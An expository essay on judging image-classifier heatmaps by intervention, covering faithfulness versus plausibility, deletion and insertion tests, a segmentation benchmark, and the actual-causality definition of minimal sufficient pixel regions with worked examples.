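# Judging image-classifier heatmaps by the smallest region that causes the prediction

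## Heatmaps and why a convincing picture is not evidence

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "goldfish" or "ambulance". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. Developers train them on a large collection of labelled photographs, using an optimisation procedure that adjusts millions of numerical weights until the network's outputs match the labels, rather than writing rules for recognising a goldfish. The finished network may be very accurate, but a reader can learn almost nothing from its weights about why it assigned a particular photograph to a particular class.

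A photograph enters the network as a grid of pixels, commonly 224 by 224, with three colour values each. Successive layers transform this grid into other grids of numbers, and near the end the network condenses the result into a single list, the feature vector (2,048 numbers in ResNet-50, a standard network). From the feature vector $h$, the last layer computes a score for each class $c$ as a weighted sum, $z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$. The softmax function, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, then converts the scores to positive numbers that add up to 1. People usually read $p_c$ as the classifier's confidence in class $c$, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Two images can get the same prediction even when their feature vectors are far apart.

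A heatmap gives every pixel in an image a score meant to show how much that pixel mattered to the classifier's output. Software usually draws it as a layer of colour over the photograph, with red where the scores are high. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) give the typical reason for wanting one in *Saliency-Bench*. If a network labels a scan as cancerous, its users would like to know whether the lesion or an artefact of the scan produced that output. A separate algorithm, called the heatmap method, computes the heatmap after the classifier has been trained. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) warn in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that explanations made after the fact may not match the real reasons for a prediction.

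### How heatmap methods work

Gradient methods rely on calculus. The gradient of a class score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when the pixel's value changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network yields it for all pixels at once. The raw gradient has a well-known defect. Once the evidence for a class is strong, the score may have levelled off, and then a small change to any single pixel makes almost no difference, however much that pixel contributed. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), gets around this by accumulating gradients along a straight path from a reference image $x'$, often plain black, to the real image $x$. The score of pixel value $i$ is

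$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha ,$$

where $f$ is the class score under study. Added up over the whole image, these scores equal $f(x) - f(x')$ exactly, a property known as completeness. It constrains the total only. Completeness leaves open whether hiding the highest-scored pixels would change the prediction.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, works further inside the network, at the last convolutional layer. In a typical classifier, this layer holds a coarse grid, perhaps 7 by 7 cells, with several hundred or more channels that each respond to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score over that channel, adds the weighted channels together, discards negative values and stretches the result to the size of the photograph. This produces a smooth blob,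 which tends to look sensible because objects in photographs are also blob-like.

Perturbation methods need no access to the network's interior. They alter the image, run the classifier again and record how the output changes. They usually alter the image by masking, which means replacing chosen pixels to hide their original content from the classifier. The network accepts only complete grids, so each hidden pixel needs a replacement, called the fill value (much of the literature says "baseline" or "reference"). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common choices of reference as all zeros, the average of the data, a sample from the training images and a blurred copy of the image. The choice can alter the result considerably. If $m$ is 1 at the pixels to keep and 0 at the pixels to hide, and $u$ is the image that supplies the fill values, the masked version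 of an image $x$ is $m \odot x + (1-m) \odot u$, where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel.

Occlusion (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014), the simplest method of this kind, slides a grey square across the image and scores each position by how far the class score falls while the square covers it. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) cuts the image into patches of similar colour, masks random combinations of them, and fits a linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are visible. Each patch's coefficient becomes the score of its pixels. RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) multiplies the image by thousands of random soft-edged masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the class score of the masked image. A pixel therefore scores high if the class score tended to be high when that pixel was visible.

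These methods often give different answers for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction (1 would mean an identical ordering). Sarpong and Commey think the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, because every method builds in its own assumptions about what a missing feature is and what to compare the prediction with. That seems right for the methods' internal mathematics. But most people who look at a heatmap draw a simpler conclusion, that the highlighted pixels determined the prediction and the others hardly mattered. Anyone with access to the classifier can check the consequences of that claim.

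### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. For a heatmap, this means how well the scores reflect what the classifier's output depends on. The paper is about language models, but its argument isn't specific to text. A heatmap can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that a test of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people don't know how the model works (if they did, they wouldn't need the explanation). They also rule out comparison with "gold" explanations that people have written or drawn beforehand. They hold that a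 plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who believes such an explanation of a recidivism score.

The best-known demonstration that plausible heatmaps can be unfaithful predates this vocabulary. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a heatmap that explains a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. In one test, they replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the class-score output towards the input, and recomputed the heatmaps at every stage. They ran this test on Inception v3, a network for ordinary photographs, and on smaller networks for images of digits and clothing. In another test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a network could fit its training set only by memorising it, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network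 trained on the true labels.

Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, two gradient methods that pass only positive signals backwards through the network, did worst. Their heatmaps barely changed as the upper layers were randomized, and still showed the outline of a bird. Plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM did change. Integrated gradients fell somewhere between, because its formula multiplies by the image's pixel values, which leaves a faint copy of the photograph in every heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no classifier, and found a close resemblance. If a picture made without the model can pass for an explanation of it, a heatmap's appearance cannot establish that the heatmap explains the model.

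Later work has narrowed the conclusions these tests support. Sundararajan and Taly replied in the same year that an earlier version of the finding about integrated gradients came from ignoring the signs of the scores and counting pixels whose score the reference image had fixed at zero. After correcting both, they found no correlation between the heatmaps of random and trained networks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the tasks were a confounder, because when the object is the only thing in the picture, heatmaps of quite different networks will look alike regardless of the method. Binder and colleagues (2023) showed that randomising from the top down preserves many large activations in the lower layers, so even a good heatmap should change only to a limited extent. They also showed that uninformative, noisy heatmaps can do very well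 on the test. Some citations of the original paper are therefore too strong. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, credit it with showing that "many" methods are largely independent of the learned weights, but the clear failures were the two guided methods. Passing the test also proves little, since a heatmap may respond to every change of weights and still rank the pixels wrongly.

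### Agreement with an outline

A common way to score a heatmap is to compare its high-scored pixels with an outline that a person has drawn around the object. The score may be the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover, or it may be whether the highest-scored pixel falls inside the outline. This method has the same defect as an opinion poll, although it looks more rigorous, because the outline records where the object is and people drew it without using any information from the classifier.

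Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin gave the standard example in their LIME paper. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on twenty photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. A faithful heatmap for one of its "wolf" predictions highlights the background and gets a very low overlap score, whereas an unfaithful heatmap that highlights the animal gets a very high one. So a low overlap score can mean that the heatmap is wrong, or that the heatmap is right and the classifier has learned something its owners would dislike. Most users of heatmaps hope to detect the second problem, but they can't tell from the overlap score which of the two they have.

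Even if accurate classifiers mostly depend on the object, they may not depend on all of it, so overlap with the object's outline may not be a fair proxy for how well a heatmap explains the prediction. Working with images of birds, everyday objects, underwater scenes and intestinal polyps, Somani (2025) notes in *Rethinking Explainer Trust* that heatmaps often highlight only part of an object while the reference outline covers the whole. If a bird's beak is enough for the classifier to identify the species, a heatmap that marks only the beak explains the prediction better than one that colours in the entire bird, yet it scores lower on overlap.

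The outlines were not always drawn as explanations. Of the eight datasets that Zhang and colleagues assembled, five have annotations by people, some of them radiologists or security inspectors. The other three, which cover pets, actions and everyday objects, use cut-outs of the foreground in place of human explanations. Zhang and colleagues do measure "alignment" with these references separately from faithfulness, which many papers do not. Scoring heatmaps against outlines is still common. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that a new variant of integrated gradients beats the next-best method by about 28 per cent on agreement with object annotations. That may well be correct as a claim about locating objects, but it doesn't show what the classifier would do without those pixels.

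### Hiding and restoring pixels in order

The alternative is to intervene on the image. One test masks the pixels in small steps, from the highest heatmap score to the lowest, and runs the classifier after each step. The deletion curve plots the confidence in the original class against the fraction of pixels masked. If the heatmap ranks the pixels that matter first, the curve falls steeply and the area under it is small. For the insertion curve, the test starts with an image of only fill values and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a good heatmap makes the confidence rise early and the area under the curve is large. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed both measures together with RISE.

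$D(k)$ is the classifier's confidence after masking the fraction $k$ of pixels that the heatmap ranks highest, and $I(k)$ is its confidence after restoring only those pixels. If both tests use the same fill values, $D(0)$ and $I(1)$ both equal the confidence on the untouched photograph, and $D(1)$ and $I(0)$ both equal the confidence on pure fill. For two heatmaps of the same prediction, each test's curves therefore have the same end points and differ in between only because the heatmaps rank the pixels differently. The calculation doesn't use a human-drawn outline, but it does depend on how the classifier behaves on partly masked pictures, which are unlike the photographs it was trained on.

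Insertion and deletion curves are now the usual measure of heatmap quality. In *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that methods that search over masked regions now get the best results on these curves. They add that such methods usually rank every region of the image, though many applications need only a small set of regions that contains the evidence.

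The habit of judging heatmaps by eye has lasted longer in neighbouring areas such as image segmentation. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel of a photograph, whereas a classifier assigns one class to the whole photograph. Heatmaps for segmentation networks are meant to show why the network labelled some region as, say, "cow". Sakib and colleagues observe that researchers have judged these heatmaps almost entirely by eye. They cite two established methods, Seg-Grad-CAM and Seg-XRes-CAM, whose own papers validated them by visual comparison and did not test them by intervention. With their benchmark, they try to supply that test.

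It uses two collections of photographs with labelled objects, Pascal VOC 2012 and SBD, and three pretrained networks. For each image Sakib and colleagues take the most frequent object class in the human labelling and the region $M$ that it occupies. Their measure of confidence, $s$, is the network's average probability for that class over the pixels of $M$. They then mask the 20 per cent of pixels inside $M$ with the highest heatmap scores, using a mean value as the fill, and compute the relative drop

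$$\frac{s(\text{original}) - s(\text{masked})}{s(\text{original})} .$$

If the average probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, for example, the drop is one third. The benchmark repeats the procedure with the top-scored 20 per cent of pixels outside $M$, where a large effect counts against the heatmap. An insertion test starts from an image of mean values and restores the top-scored pixels inside $M$. The benchmark also records running time and how stable each heatmap is under slight noise, blur, flipping and changes in brightness or contrast.

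Sakib and colleagues compared four methods. GPA is Seg-Grad-CAM, which averages the gradients. EGA is Seg-XRes-CAM, which multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell without averaging. RIA is a form of occlusion that masks the cells of a 14-by-14 grid and records the drop in $s$ for each. DEA, their own proposal, combines the EGA heatmap $G$ and the RIA heatmap $R$ as $0.65\,G(1 + 0.35R) + 0.35R$. This raises a pixel's score where the two heatmaps agree and keeps some of the occlusion evidence where the gradients are weak.

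| Method | Drop in confidence when the top 20% is masked | Insertion gain, SBD | Insertion gain, VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIA (occlusion) | largest | 0.097 | 0.031 |
| DEA (combined) | second | 0.114 | 0.074 |
| EGA (gradient) | smaller than DEA in every run | 0.226 | 0.060 |
| GPA (gradient) | smaller than DEA in every run | 0.281 | 0.123 |

DEA beat EGA on the deletion test in all 11 runs on SBD and all 6 on VOC. It also beat GPA in every run that allowed the comparison, 9 on SBD and 6 on VOC. EGA was the fastest method and the most stable under small changes to the image. So the most stable heatmaps were not the ones whose top pixels affected the network most, and nobody could have noticed this by looking at them.

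The result deserves some caution. RIA builds its heatmap by masking cells and measuring the fall in $s$, and the deletion test scores heatmaps in nearly the same way, by masking pixels, which gives RIA an advantage. The comparison includes no random heatmap, which would have shown how much of the drop comes from masking any fifth of an object. The 11 runs on SBD share networks and data, two of them are variations in the settings, and Sakib and colleagues say they ran no formal significance tests.

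For EGA on VOC, the average size of the effect of masking pixels *outside* the object was 0.982, and with DeepLabV3, one of the three networks, it reached about 2.565. A probability cannot fall below zero, so a relative drop cannot exceed 1. The average could reach 2.565 only if hiding the surroundings more than doubled the network's confidence in the object in some images. Sakib and colleagues attribute the outlier to that particular network. It probably also matters that $M$ comes from the human labelling and not from the network's own output. Where the network had largely missed the object, its starting confidence was close to zero, so even a modest rise was very large in relative terms.

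The insertion results are harder to explain away. The method whose top pixels had the largest effect when hidden had the smallest effect when they were restored, and GPA, one of the two methods that trailed on deletion, came first. The spread between runs is wide (0.281 ± 0.196 for GPA on SBD), but this reversal occurs on both datasets. Sakib and colleagues attribute it to insertion favouring broad heatmaps, and decline to rank methods by insertion. That is defensible for a benchmark, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement between the two tests. The pixels whose removal damages a prediction need not be the ones whose presence is enough to restore it, and "the pixels that mattered" could mean either.

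## What it means for pixels to cause a prediction

Masking pixels and restoring them are both causal experiments, but what they show depends on what counts as a cause. The work on region size uses the theory of actual causality, which the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl first published in 2001. Halpern (2015) explains in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that an actual cause is a particular fact that led to a particular outcome. An example is one man's thirty years of smoking leading to his cancer last year, as opposed to the general claim that "smoking causes lung cancer". A heatmap concerns one output for one photograph, so actual causality is the relevant kind.

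### Actual causes

The test lawyers call "but for", under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A, fails when there is a backup cause. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if hers had not. The but-for test therefore implies that Suzy's throw was not a cause, which is plainly wrong. Photographs contain many such backups. For example, a classifier may still output "dog" when either the muzzle or the ears are masked, because the other is enough.

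Halpern and Pearl's remedy begins with a causal model, in which each variable is either exogenous, meaning that factors outside the model fix its value, or has a structural equation that gives its value in terms of other variables. A complete setting of the exogenous variables is called a context. The equations work in only one direction. If the equation for $X$ is $X = U + Y$, then changing $Y$ changes $X$, but forcing $X$ to a new value leaves $Y$ unchanged. An intervention forces a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation with that value and recomputing whatever depends on it. The models have no feedback loops, so the context and the interventions together determine every value.

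For the bottle, five variables that are each 0 or 1 are enough. $ST$ and $BT$ record whether Suzy and Billy throw, $SH$ and $BH$ whether their rocks hit, and $BS$ whether the bottle shatters. With $\wedge$ for "and", $\vee$ for "or" and $\neg$ for "not", the equations are

$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = BT \wedge \neg SH, \qquad BS = SH \vee BH .$$

Both children throw, so $SH = 1$, $BH = 0$ and $BS = 1$.

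The 2015 definition has three conditions. A set of facts $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if:

- AC1: the facts and the outcome both actually hold;
- AC2: there are other values $x'$, and a possibly empty set $W$ of other variables, such that $\varphi$ fails when an intervention sets $X$ to $x'$ and holds the variables in $W$ at the values they actually had;
- AC3: no strict subset of $X$ is enough to meet AC1 and AC2.

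When $W$ is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. Suzy's throw passes AC2 with $W = \{BH\}$, because the bottle survives if $ST$ is set to 0 while $BH$ is held at 0, its actual value, since Billy's rock did not hit. Billy's throw fails because $SH$ is 1 whether or not he throws, whatever $W$ is. AC3 excludes causes that include unnecessary parts. Without it, as Halpern notes, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together be a cause of a fire.

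The 2001 and 2005 versions allowed an analyst to give the variables in $W$ values they never had, for instance by supposing that Billy did not throw, so they needed a further condition to stop Billy's throw from counting as a cause. Holding $W$ at its actual values makes that condition unnecessary, but it also means that many causes are groups of facts. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) describe two arsonists who each drop a match in a forest so dry that one match would burn it down. The pair of matches is an actual cause of the fire, since both would have to be absent for the forest to survive, while each match alone is only part of a cause.

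Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the right one, and that the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful. So it is fair to judge the theory's application to images by its usefulness too.

### A classifier as a causal model

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, apply the theory with a very plain model. Take a classifier $N$ and a photograph $x$. Each pixel $i$ gets a variable $v_i$, which is 1 if the pixel has its original value and 0 if a fill value, chosen in advance, replaces it. One more variable, $O$, is 1 if the partly masked photograph gets the same top class as the full one, and 0 otherwise. With $u$ again standing for the image that supplies the fill values,

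$$O = 1 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad N\big(v \odot x + (1-v) \odot u\big) = N(x).$$

The equation for $O$ is the only substantive structural equation, since the context fixes the mask. The model has two levels, pixels and output (hence "depth 2"), and the equation for $O$ represents everything inside the network. Running the classifier on a masked image computes the value of $O$, so nobody has to write the equation down or look inside the network. The drawback of this simplicity is that $O$ does not record the classifier's confidence, so a prediction that barely survives masking counts the same as one that survives easily.

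Two contexts matter for what follows. In the full context every $v_i$ is 1, and $O$ is 1 by construction. In the blank context every $v_i$ is 0, and $O$ is normally 0. Chockler and colleagues define an explanation of the prediction as a set of pixels $V_{exp}$ that satisfies two conditions:

- EXIM1: $(M, \text{blank}) \models [V_{exp} \leftarrow 1](O = 1)$;
- EXIM2: no strict subset of $V_{exp}$ satisfies EXIM1.

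EXIM1 says that in the model $M$, starting from the blank context, setting the variables in $V_{exp}$ to 1 makes $O$ equal to 1. In other words, restoring only these pixels to a fully masked image makes the classifier predict the original class again. A set that satisfies EXIM1 is a sufficient region. EXIM2 adds that the set must be inclusion-minimal, meaning that no proper subset of it is sufficient.

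Establishing EXIM2 generally requires ruling out every smaller subset of the region. Checking that the class is lost when any single pixel is dropped isn't enough, because dropping two pixels together might bring the class back. Ruling out every subset is infeasible for real photographs, so software computes approximate explanations instead of exact ones.

The blank image can also cause a problem, because a classifier must assign it some class. With a plain black fill, the blank image is the same for every photograph. If a classifier labels a black square "television", then every photograph that it labels "television" satisfies EXIM1 with no pixels restored. Chockler and colleagues accept this and say that the only explanation is then the empty set. That answer is unlikely to satisfy a user, though it correctly indicates that the test has nothing to measure.

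Halpern's notion of explanation is stricter, because the facts must suffice in every context in a given set. For pixels, this could mean a region that yields the class whatever the rest of the image contains. Chockler and colleagues compare that requirement to the one in Anchors, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018, and reject it because they find its results on images much less intuitive. Their definition therefore requires a region to be sufficient only against one particular fill.

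### Four pixels

An artificial classifier small enough to check by hand makes the definitions easier to follow. Its images have four pixels, $p_1$ to $p_4$. It outputs "dog" if $p_3$ is visible, or if $p_1$ and $p_2$ both are, and "cat" otherwise. For an image labelled "dog", the structural equation is

$$O = v_3 \vee (v_1 \wedge v_2).$$

Eight of the 16 possible masks leave $p_3$ visible, and all eight keep the prediction "dog". Two of the eight masks that hide $p_3$ also keep it, because they show both $p_1$ and $p_2$ (one with $p_4$ and one without). This gives ten sufficient regions, most of which contain unnecessary pixels. For example, $\{p_1, p_3, p_4\}$ is still sufficient without $p_1$ and $p_4$. Only $\{p_3\}$ and $\{p_1, p_2\}$ satisfy EXIM2, so the prediction has exactly two explanations, and neither contains $p_4$.

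The region $\{p_1, p_2\}$ is inclusion-minimal, because neither pixel alone is sufficient, and neither is the empty set. It is not the smallest sufficient region, because $\{p_3\}$ is also sufficient and has only one pixel. Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, makes the same distinction in diagnosing faulty circuits. He calls a diagnosis minimal if it contains no smaller diagnosis, and minimum if no other diagnosis has fewer components. The distinction matters when explanations are measured by their size.

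Suppose one heatmap ranks $p_3$ first and another ranks $p_1$ and $p_2$ first. Restoring pixels in each heatmap's order recovers "dog" after a quarter of the image for the first heatmap and after half for the second. Both heatmaps lead to a genuine explanation. A third heatmap that ranks $p_4$ first and $p_3$ second also needs half the image, although $p_4$ has no effect on the prediction. Counting pixels therefore cannot distinguish the larger of two genuine explanations from the smaller one with irrelevant pixels added.

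Real photographs probably contain many such alternatives. In Chockler and Halpern's example, software might find that a cat's ears and nose are enough for the label, or its tail and hind paws, or its front paws and fur. They consider all of these perfectly acceptable explanations.

### Reading the cause from the blank image

EXIM1 and EXIM2 do not mention actual causes, but Chockler and colleagues prove a lemma that connects explanations to them. If the blank image and the photograph get different classes, then a set of pixels $V_{exp}$ is an explanation if and only if $V_{exp} = 0$, meaning that these pixels are all hidden, is an actual cause of $O = 0$ in the blank context.

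The proof matches the conditions one by one, with $\{p_1, p_2\}$ as the example here. AC1 holds because in the blank context both pixels are hidden and the output is "cat". AC2 follows from EXIM1 because restoring $p_1$ and $p_2$ turns $O$ from 0 to 1 without holding anything else fixed, so $W$ can be empty.

To get from AC2 back to EXIM1, suppose that AC2 holds with some set $W$ of other pixels held at their actual values. In the blank context, those pixels stay hidden. They would have stayed hidden anyway, because restoring $p_1$ and $p_2$ does not affect any other pixel, so $W$ can be dropped. Each pixel variable has only two values, so the only possible change is to restore a pixel. If AC2 held with some pixel of the set still hidden, that pixel would be unnecessary and AC3 would exclude it. Restoring the whole set therefore makes $O$ equal to 1, which is EXIM1. AC3 and EXIM2 are then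 the same minimality condition.

The proof is short because $W$ isn't needed. Suzy's throw needed $W = \{BH\}$ because whether she threw affected whether Billy's rock hit. In the pixel model, no pixel affects another on the way to the output, so an actual cause is a but-for cause in which several facts may have to change together. The hard part of Halpern's definition, which deals with Suzy and Billy, plays no role here. Research on images mainly gains from the theory an exact statement of what is being claimed and proofs about how hard it is to compute. These are useful, but the long debate over the definition adds little support for this use of it.

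The direction of the lemma matters more. The lemma explains why the blank image does *not* get the label "dog", for example because $p_3$ is hidden, but a person looking at a heatmap wants to know why the fully visible photograph does get it. The same model can also address that question. An actual cause of $O = 1$ in the full context is a destroying region, meaning an inclusion-minimal set of pixels whose masking changes the class, and this is generally a different set. The pixel $p_3$ is not a destroying region by itself, because $p_1$ and $p_2$ still yield "dog" when $p_3$ is masked. It is therefore only part of an actual cause in the photograph, although it is an actual cause on its own in the blank image.

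The lemma is still correct, but "the pixels that caused the prediction" is a loose paraphrase of it. An accurate but clumsy paraphrase is "pixels whose absence causes the blank image to lack the prediction".

### Degrees of responsibility

A heatmap scores every pixel, but a set of pixels either is a cause or isn't. The theory connects the two through the degree of responsibility. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) introduced this measure and defined it as $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the outcome depends on the fact in question. Anything that is not a cause gets 0.

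Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have reversed the result alone, so $k = 0$ and each has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each supporter has responsibility 1/6. At 1001–0, each has responsibility 1/501. Suzy's responsibility for the broken bottle is 1/2, and Billy's is 0. Bertossi gives a similar example with a classifier that has four binary features. Changing the first feature alone changes the label, so it has responsibility 1. Changing the second changes the label only if the third and fourth change as well, so its responsibility is 1/3 if no smaller set of extra changes is enough.

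Chockler and colleagues use a simpler formula in the 2026 paper. The sufficient responsibility of a pixel is $1/|V_{exp}|$, where $V_{exp}$ is the smallest explanation that contains the pixel, or 0 if no explanation contains it. In the four-pixel image, $p_3$ forms an explanation alone and gets 1. $p_1$ and $p_2$ form an explanation only together, so each gets 1/2, and $p_4$ gets 0.

To connect this to the older notion, they use a version from Halpern's 2019 book, $1/(|X| + |W|)$, where $X$ and $W$ are as in the definition of an actual cause and are chosen to make their combined size as small as possible. This gives the same answers as before: 1/6 for the 11–0 vote, because six votes must change together to overturn the result, and 1/2 for Suzy's case, which has one fact to change and one to hold fixed. For pixels, $W$ is empty, so the formula reduces to one over the size of the explanation.

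As with the lemma, the agreement holds only when responsibility is read from the blank image. Read from the full photograph, the 2004 definition gives a different ranking:

| Pixel | Responsibility, read from the blank image | Responsibility, read from the full photograph |
|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $p_2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $p_3$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| $p_4$ | 0 | 0 |

In the full photograph, masking $p_3$ makes no difference until $p_1$ or $p_2$ is masked too, so $k = 1$. Masking $p_1$ makes no difference until $p_3$ is masked, so again $k = 1$, and the same is true of $p_2$. All three pixels are therefore equally responsible. A preprint with the same title, by Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2025), defined responsibility this way, starting from the unmasked image and counting how many other pixels must be masked before the pixel becomes critical. The definition in the journal version ranks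 $p_3$ above the other two.

The change affects more than an occasional tie. If a classifier needs $p_1$ and $p_2$ together, each pixel has responsibility 1 in the full photograph, since masking either one loses the class, but only 1/2 in the blank image. If either pixel is enough without the other, each has responsibility 1/2 in the photograph and 1 in the blank image. Responsibility in the photograph falls when other pixels can replace the one being measured, just as a voter's responsibility falls in a landslide. Responsibility in the blank image falls when a pixel is only enough in combination with others. Both quantities seem reasonable to measure, but they are different, even though both are called responsibility.

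The journal version is not entirely consistent about which definition it uses. The pseudocode for ReX, Chockler and colleagues' tool for assigning responsibility to blocks of pixels, still computes $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of masked blocks. But when they discuss two blocks that the classifier needs together, they give each a responsibility of 0.5, which fits the new definition. Counting masked blocks from the full photograph would give each a responsibility of 1, because masking either one alone changes the prediction.

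### Are pixels causally independent?

The lemma drops $W$ on the assumption that restoring some pixels doesn't change the others. Chockler and Halpern formalize this assumption in their 2024 paper by defining the variables in a set as causally independent if setting some of them never changes the values of the rest. Independence also simplifies the use of Halpern's full definition of explanation, which requires an explanation to both guarantee the outcome and contain part of an actual cause. Chockler and Halpern prove that when the pixels are independent, and under some mild conditions that the pixel model meets, a minimal set that guarantees the outcome also contains part of an actual cause.

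Covering the pixels that show a cat's ear does not change the pixels that show its eye. Chockler and colleagues use this example in the preprint to defend the assumption, which can sound absurd because the pixels below a cat's ear very likely show its eye. In the journal version, they grant more generally that the data are full of correlations, because a real scene produced them, but argue that altering some pixels only disrupts those correlations and does not change the other pixels. They point to their "Photobombing" dataset, made by laying random patches of colour over ordinary photographs. Each result is a valid image in which every uncovered pixel is unchanged, just as when a real object stands in front of the camera's subject.

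This is surely correct for a stored image. Chockler and Halpern are less confident in the 2024 paper, even though the journal version refers readers to it for a fuller discussion. They imagine two coupled pixels in which switching on the first forces the second off, even if the second has power. An image counts as "active" if either pixel is on. The but-for test fails here as it does in the story of Suzy and Billy. Chockler and Halpern conclude that there may well be causal connections between pixels and that no current approach to explanation seems to deal with them. The two positions are compatible if one concerns stored images and the other concerns how images are produced. Coupling in a sensor affects how an image is produced, but once the image is a file, a program can mask or otherwise edit any pixel without changing the others.

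Chockler and colleagues accept that assuming independence may give inaccurate results for concept bottleneck models and other models said to learn causes and not just correlations. A concept bottleneck model first estimates a list of human-named properties, such as wing colour, and then computes the class from that list. In the preprint, they made the same concession about tabular and spectral data.

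These concessions are hard to reconcile with the defence. Changing a person's age in a table does not change the entry for years of employment, so the cells of a stored table are just as independent as the pixels of a stored photograph. The problem is that the edited row may describe an impossible person, such as a twelve-year-old with thirty years of employment. The classifier will still return a label for that row, but few people would trust the label to show how it treats real applicants. Worries about independence in tables seem to be largely worries about inputs that make no sense, and those worries apply to photographs too.

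### Whether a masked image means anything to the network

Independence guarantees that an intervention changes only the intended pixels, but not that the network's output on the resulting image is informative. The equation for $O$ has a value for every mask because the network always returns some class, but nearly all masks produce out-of-distribution images, unlike the photographs in the training data. The Photobombing images don't show whether the output is informative on such images, because a patch leaves most of the picture in view. The explanations that ReX finds average between 3 and 5 per cent of the image, so the images used to verify them are more than nine-tenths fill.

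Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, describe a photograph that ResNet50 labels "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A small region of the photograph gets the same label with a confidence of 0.04, which can be enough for the top class when the rest of the probability is spread over hundreds of other classes. Under EXIM1, this region recovers the prediction, although the network has hardly recognised a washbasin if it assigns 96 per cent of its probability to other classes.

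The paper's other example is a photograph of a ladybug. One set of pixels is sufficient for "ladybug", but adding a few more pixels from the photograph (the paper gives the number as 10 in one place and 20 in another) changes the label to "adolescent newt". The full photograph is labeled "ladybug" again. In the four-pixel classifier, restoring more of the image never loses the prediction. Real classifiers lack this property, which is called monotonicity. A region that is sufficient against a blank background may therefore not be sufficient against a partly restored one, which makes it harder to say that the classifier relied on that region in the full photograph.

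Kelly and Chockler respond by strengthening the definitions. One variant requires the region to keep at least a chosen fraction $\delta$ of the original confidence, and another requires it to yield the class with several different fills. Both would exclude some flukes, but neither ensures that any of the test images resembles a photograph.

The causal literature has ways to express this objection. In 2004 Chockler and Halpern described a refinement of the original definition that admits only "allowable" settings of the variables, so that nobody can demonstrate causation with an unreasonable contingency. For example, one might disallow the setting in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy does, but his perfectly aimed rock misses. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, went further and argued that structural equations need to be supplemented with a theory of defaults,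 or what normally happens. Deciding which settings to allow remains awkward for the theory, because the 2015 definition uses the setting in which Billy's rock inexplicably misses to show that Suzy's throw was a cause.

The depth-2 model has no list of allowable masks and no measure of normality, so it treats a photograph with one corner covered and a photograph reduced to a few scattered specks as equally good evidence. Someone can object to the specks and still accept every step of the lemma. Anyone can run the network to confirm that restoring a region brings back the label. But the depth-2 model cannot show whether the network reaches "dog" from the specks in anything like the way it does from the whole photograph, because the model represents everything between the pixels and the label as a single equation.

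## Regions that keep the prediction and regions that change it

An experimenter can measure how small a region settles a prediction in two ways. One is to start from a blank image and restore pixels from the photograph until the classifier outputs the original class. The other is to start from the full photograph and mask pixels until the class changes. The restored and masked regions can differ widely in size. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) give the example of a photograph of seals. A small scrap showing part of one seal's face, including the whiskers, gets the label "seal" with more than 90 per cent confidence, although they think even a person would find it hard to recognise. Removing the prediction requires masking a much larger region.

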